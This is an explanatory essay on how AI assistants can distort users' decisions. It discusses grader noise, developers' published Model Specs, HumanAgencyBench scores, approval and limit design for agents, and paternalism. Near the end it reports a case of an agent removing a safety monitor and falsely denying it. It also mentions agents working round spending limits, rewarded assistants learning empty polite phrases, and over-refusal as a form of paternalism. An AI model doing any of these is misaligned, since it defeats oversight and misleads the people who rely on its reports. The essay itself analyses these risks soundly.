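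This is better than the thumbs-up ratings would suggest, but a developer who wants fewer such answers still has to add something to the training. The average may also be flat because the preference model scores disempowering answers higher for some requests and lower for others. Choosing among 32 finished answers changes an assistant's behaviour much less than a full training run can, so a preference too slight to show up here could still matter.

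The grader was noisy too. Opus sometimes gave different verdicts on answers that had no apparent difference. In other cases it judged answers with identical advice differently because one added something like "but you know best". Sharma and colleagues think the true effect may be smaller than they measured, although random errors could equally hide a real preference. The second problem would be worse in training, because an assistant rewarded by this grader might learn to add a polite phrase and go on making the same decisions.

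Sharma and colleagues suggest training on long-term outcomes, generating examples of the desired behaviour, and having assistants check in with users occasionally. The simulated shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues gives some support to delayed ratings. Sharma and colleagues also suggest that an assistant could distort a person's actions less if it remembered their values. That seems plausible, but in the UK trial of everyday advice, people were slightly more likely to follow a chatbot that had their personal details. Remembering more about users could therefore also make bad advice more persuasive.

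Current safeguards may also cover too little of the conversation. Anthropic says its own safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges, so they can miss a pattern that develops over weeks. For example, a user's fortieth request for help with a text message about the same relationship might justify asking whether they still want help with every reply, even though a single request would be unremarkable. Anthropic also considers reducing flattery necessary but not sufficient, because users often hand over decisions willingly.

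### Two replies to one request

In their rating schema, Sharma and colleagues give the best rating to an assistant that helps people clarify their goals and leaves the choice to them. In practice, this means asking about the person's goals when the answer depends on them, offering more than one option, saying what is uncertain, and suggesting that the person check the advice before taking a step that is hard to reverse.

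Suppose someone's manager, Tom, has just criticised them in front of the whole team. They ask an AI for a resignation email to send tonight. A directive reply might be:

> Send this now: "Tom, I resign with immediate effect. Today showed me that nobody here respects my work." Don't sleep on it or you'll lose your nerve.

A collaborative reply might be:

> Here's a draft: "Dear Tom, I am writing to resign. I will confirm my last day once I have checked my notice period." I left out today's meeting because I don't know if you want to raise it. I also haven't seen your contract, so it's worth checking the notice period before you send this. Would you still want to leave if Tom apologised? If you might stay, I can write a complaint instead. A resignation can be hard to take back, so it may help to show this to someone you trust first.

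The collaborative reply still contains an email the person could send immediately. The reply treats the notice period as a fact to look up and the decision to leave as the person's alone. The AI's question gives the person a reason to work out what they want before they send anything, and it points them to a contract and a friend. They could use either for an independent review, which the question itself doesn't provide.

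Someone who decided to resign months ago will find the question in this reply unnecessary, and if an assistant added a paragraph like this to every email, users would soon skip to the draft. The extra sentences still make sense here because the email is consequential and the user has mentioned only one bad day.

### The rules that developers have published

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. Documents like this can directly affect training because developers often use them to generate examples for the model to learn from.

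The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganised the rules around five values because its models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. One of these values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

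Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage on regret from the new version of the spec, in which OpenAI observes that "on reflection a user might regret sending an angry email". The model can raise such considerations and help the user think. It should also check with people when it expects that they might not endorse their own request on reflection, but it must not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. Mowshowitz takes OpenAI's position to be that the AI should warn people about a bad idea and then let them go ahead.

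He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so the model learns little from them about difficult cases. The angry email is arguably an obvious case, since few people would object to pausing before sending it. A harder case would be a calm message ending a friendship, from someone who may have been considering it for a year or for ten minutes. The rule gives the model a reason to ask how long, but little help in deciding when the question would be intrusive.

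Other rules address errors described in earlier sections. In the previous year's version, OpenAI (2025) told its assistant to identify which actions depended on assumptions about the user's goals, ask clarifying questions when appropriate, and express uncertainty. In August 2026 the company clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section on being clear about their capabilities and limits (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026). A model that followed both rules should be less likely to diagnose a user's husband after hearing one side of a quarrel. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* also refers to a commitment to optimise answers for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time spent without benefit to them.

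Anthropic has a comparable document, a constitution for Claude. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules of action. Rules should make it easier for outsiders to check a transcript against what the company promised. An assistant with good character might handle situations nobody foresaw better, but it is harder to tell exactly when such an assistant has failed.

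Published rules are evidence of what a company intends, but its models may not fully follow them. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec and is testing new training methods to teach the values. Most of the rules are also defaults that users and the developers of other products can change.

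### Measuring support for users' autonomy

Outsiders can test whether models behave as their developers intend. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on six kinds of behaviour that it treats as supporting people's control over their own lives. GPT-4.1 wrote the test messages, and the researchers kept 500 for each behaviour. Another OpenAI model, o3, scored each answer by deducting points from ten. For instance, an assistant lost four points if it asked a clarifying question but missed the most important missing information.

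| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid value manipulation | Holds an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, that conflicts with a conventional benefit such as money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Sends a paragraph containing one false statement | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the AI to make a major life decision and promises to act on its answer | 39.2% |
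| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance on a problem without being told the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes that the AI become, say, a boyfriend or financial adviser | 33.0% |
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks something but leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |

The test most closely related to action distortion measures whether models leave important decisions to the user. In early trials the models consistently did so, so the researchers made the test harder by adding reasons why the AI should decide, such as the user's stress. Anthropic's models then averaged 59.5%, Google's 42.5%, Meta's 30.3%, OpenAI's 26.1% and xAI's 17.8%. Models from the same company also differed widely, with OpenAI's o3 scoring 48.8% and its GPT-4.1 scoring 3.5%.

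Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding value manipulation, at 25.1%. They often left big decisions to the user, but tended to steer people with unusual values towards conventional ones. For action distortion, this steering may be more serious than making the decision outright, because users can see when an AI has decided for them but may not notice that it has given more weight to money than they would. However, the researchers tested this with eccentric values, such as a preference for palindromes, to avoid political and religious disputes. A model that questions such a preference might still respect someone's wish to live near their parents.

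These scores are a poor guide to today's assistants, because the newest models in the test, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, date from 2025. Some newer models scored higher than older ones on one measure but lower on another. Four of the newest models scored between 62% and 81% for asking clarifying questions, while 12 older ones scored under 10%. But on social boundaries, Anthropic's models fell from around 90% for three versions of Claude 3.5 to between 12% and 24% for Claude 4. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that better general capabilities don't reliably bring more support for users' agency.

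o3's scoring looks reasonable. When 468 people assessed 900 of the answers, o3's agreement with the average human score was 0.58, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Individuals' agreement with the average of the other people was only 0.32, so people evidently disagree a lot about what supports someone's agency.

A more important limitation is that each test consists of a single message, so the benchmark can't show how an assistant behaves when a user hands over one decision after another. Its results may also not carry over to real products, which add many instructions of their own. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 67% for asking clarifying questions, but the score dropped with almost any addition to the request, such as a word limit.

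Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to treat the scores as targets. An assistant could score higher by asking a question before every answer, which would annoy people who know their request is vague and just want the AI's best guess. Showing whether any of these behaviours reduces regret would require a randomised trial comparing assistants that ask about people's aims with ones that answer at once.

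### Agents that act and ask for approval

An AI agent carries out tasks itself, such as sending emails or buying things. Someone who drafts an email with a chatbot has to copy the draft and press "send", which gives them a last chance to reread it. An agent can remove that step, so a request for approval may be the person's only chance to review the action. An agent's action still counts as action distortion if it goes against the person's values.

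In September 2026, OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* described the safeguards for dots, its always-on agents that each have their own computer and work across the apps their user connects. Users give a dot goals, define what it may do alone, and can add custom rules. A separate check takes place before the dot acts. If another AI model performs this check, that model may share the agent's blind spots, as other pairs of models do.

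Payments get more protection. OpenAI's *Release notes* (2026) for November describe a wallet that lets an agent, called a dot, make purchases. Before the agent pays, the user reviews the merchant, items, total and card, then authorises the purchase with their face or fingerprint. This review should catch a wrong size or price, but it is much less likely to catch a purchase that the agent talked the user into, because the details will match what the user expects.

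Requests for approval also become less effective when there are too many of them. Suppose one request in 1,000 is bad, and reading a request properly takes 30 seconds. The user then spends more than eight hours reading for each bad request, which costs £150 if their time is worth £18 an hour. If they catch 60% of the bad requests, reading is worthwhile only when a bad one would do more than £250 of damage on average. Approving calendar changes without reading them is sensible, but a person who has learned to click "approve" on 50 of them may do the same when the next request is to cancel a lease.

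A high approval rate doesn't show that this has happened. In the example, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests, and someone who never read any would approve 100%. To tell them apart, a company would have to measure how many bad requests people stop, perhaps by planting some that would do no harm if approved, as in the reliance drills that Hunter and colleagues propose.

It therefore makes sense for an agent to ask rarely and to limit the harm from its mistakes. Three kinds of design do this.

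| Design | What it changes | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A preview of the exact message, recipient or price | The share of errors that the user catches | The error isn't visible in the preview, such as a hotel booking that can't be cancelled |
| Undo, such as holding an email for ten minutes before it goes out | The damage from an error, if the user notices it | The agent sends the email at night and the user reads it in the morning |
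| A limit, such as a spending cap or a ban on deleting files | The largest possible damage | Many small purchases add up, or the agent finds a way round the limit |

An agent with a £100 daily spending cap and a way to restore deleted files could do most routine work without asking for approval. It would then ask only before actions like signing a contract or messaging a user's family, where a preview is worth reading.

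OpenAI's new rules partly address the failures in the last column. Mowshowitz reports that GPT should not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden act or doing it indirectly. It should also treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when a task looks like a test, unless explicitly told otherwise. But OpenAI now lets users override the rule about controlling and communicating side effects, which previously nobody could override. Mowshowitz regrets this change but notes that it may make little practical difference, because users already had considerable control.

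Undo and limits also depend on an accurate record of what the agent did. Constantin describes a case, which OpenAI made public in October 2026, of an agent that got rid of a safety monitor and then falsely denied it. No customer regretted a purchase or message as a result, but the same behaviour would be a serious problem in that situation. Someone who asks their agent whether it has emailed the landlord, and is falsely told it hasn't, won't try to recall the email. It is safer to keep a log that the agent can't edit and that includes the actual messages and payments, not only the agent's summary.

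### Is it paternalistic to hold back an answer?

Adults who ask a clear question can reasonably expect an answer. An assistant that responds to "should I take this job?" with questions about values may seem evasive or condescending, and may fail the people who need it most. When a chatbot tells people to consult a professional, someone who can't afford a lawyer and has a hearing tomorrow may get no advice at all, while someone whose sister is a lawyer loses little. People are also entitled to defer to others, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that users' liking for disempowering answers could reflect a robust desire to defer.

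In the passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants substitutes its own judgment for theirs, "risking paternalism or worse". A model that refuses to answer because the user might regret the result comes close to this, since it has decided that the user is better off without its opinion.

The objection also affects how to read the benchmark. Sturgeon and colleagues assume that people shouldn't rely on current models to make consequential decisions in one brief exchange. In their test, a typical model hesitated but still recommended a course of action, which helps explain the low scores. For someone with no other adviser, a hesitant recommendation may be more useful than a perfect refusal. The assumption also weakens as models improve, at least for questions with a right answer.

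An assistant can give a direct answer and still prompt the user to check it. The trials in the previous section suggest that general reminders to verify do little, so the prompt has to name a particular fact and a way to confirm it. For example, the assistant could tell a tenant with a court notice that the deadline appears to be Friday, that missing it could lose them the case, and that the court office can confirm the date by phone. The tenant gets an answer immediately and can check it with one call, without paying legal fees.

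When the answer depends on what the user wants, the assistant can explain how. For example, "If you want to stay friends, send the second draft; if you don't, send the first" is a direct answer that leaves the choice of aim to the user. It takes a few seconds longer to read than a single draft, but the user can make that choice without consulting anyone else or setting aside an evening.

For people in acute crisis, Sharma and colleagues put immediate safety ahead of empowerment, and warn that trying to protect someone's autonomy could do harm if it delays help. An AI should give a person in danger a clear instruction and an emergency number before asking any questions about their values.

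People who don't want the prompts pose a harder problem. Because most of OpenAI's rules are defaults, users can often ask for answers without questions or caveats, and those who already let an AI run much of their lives may be among the most likely to do so. Overruling them would be paternalistic. A reasonable compromise is to respect the request for everyday matters but keep a one-sentence, specific warning for serious acts that are hard to undo, such as "this will end your tenancy, and the landlord doesn't have to take you back".
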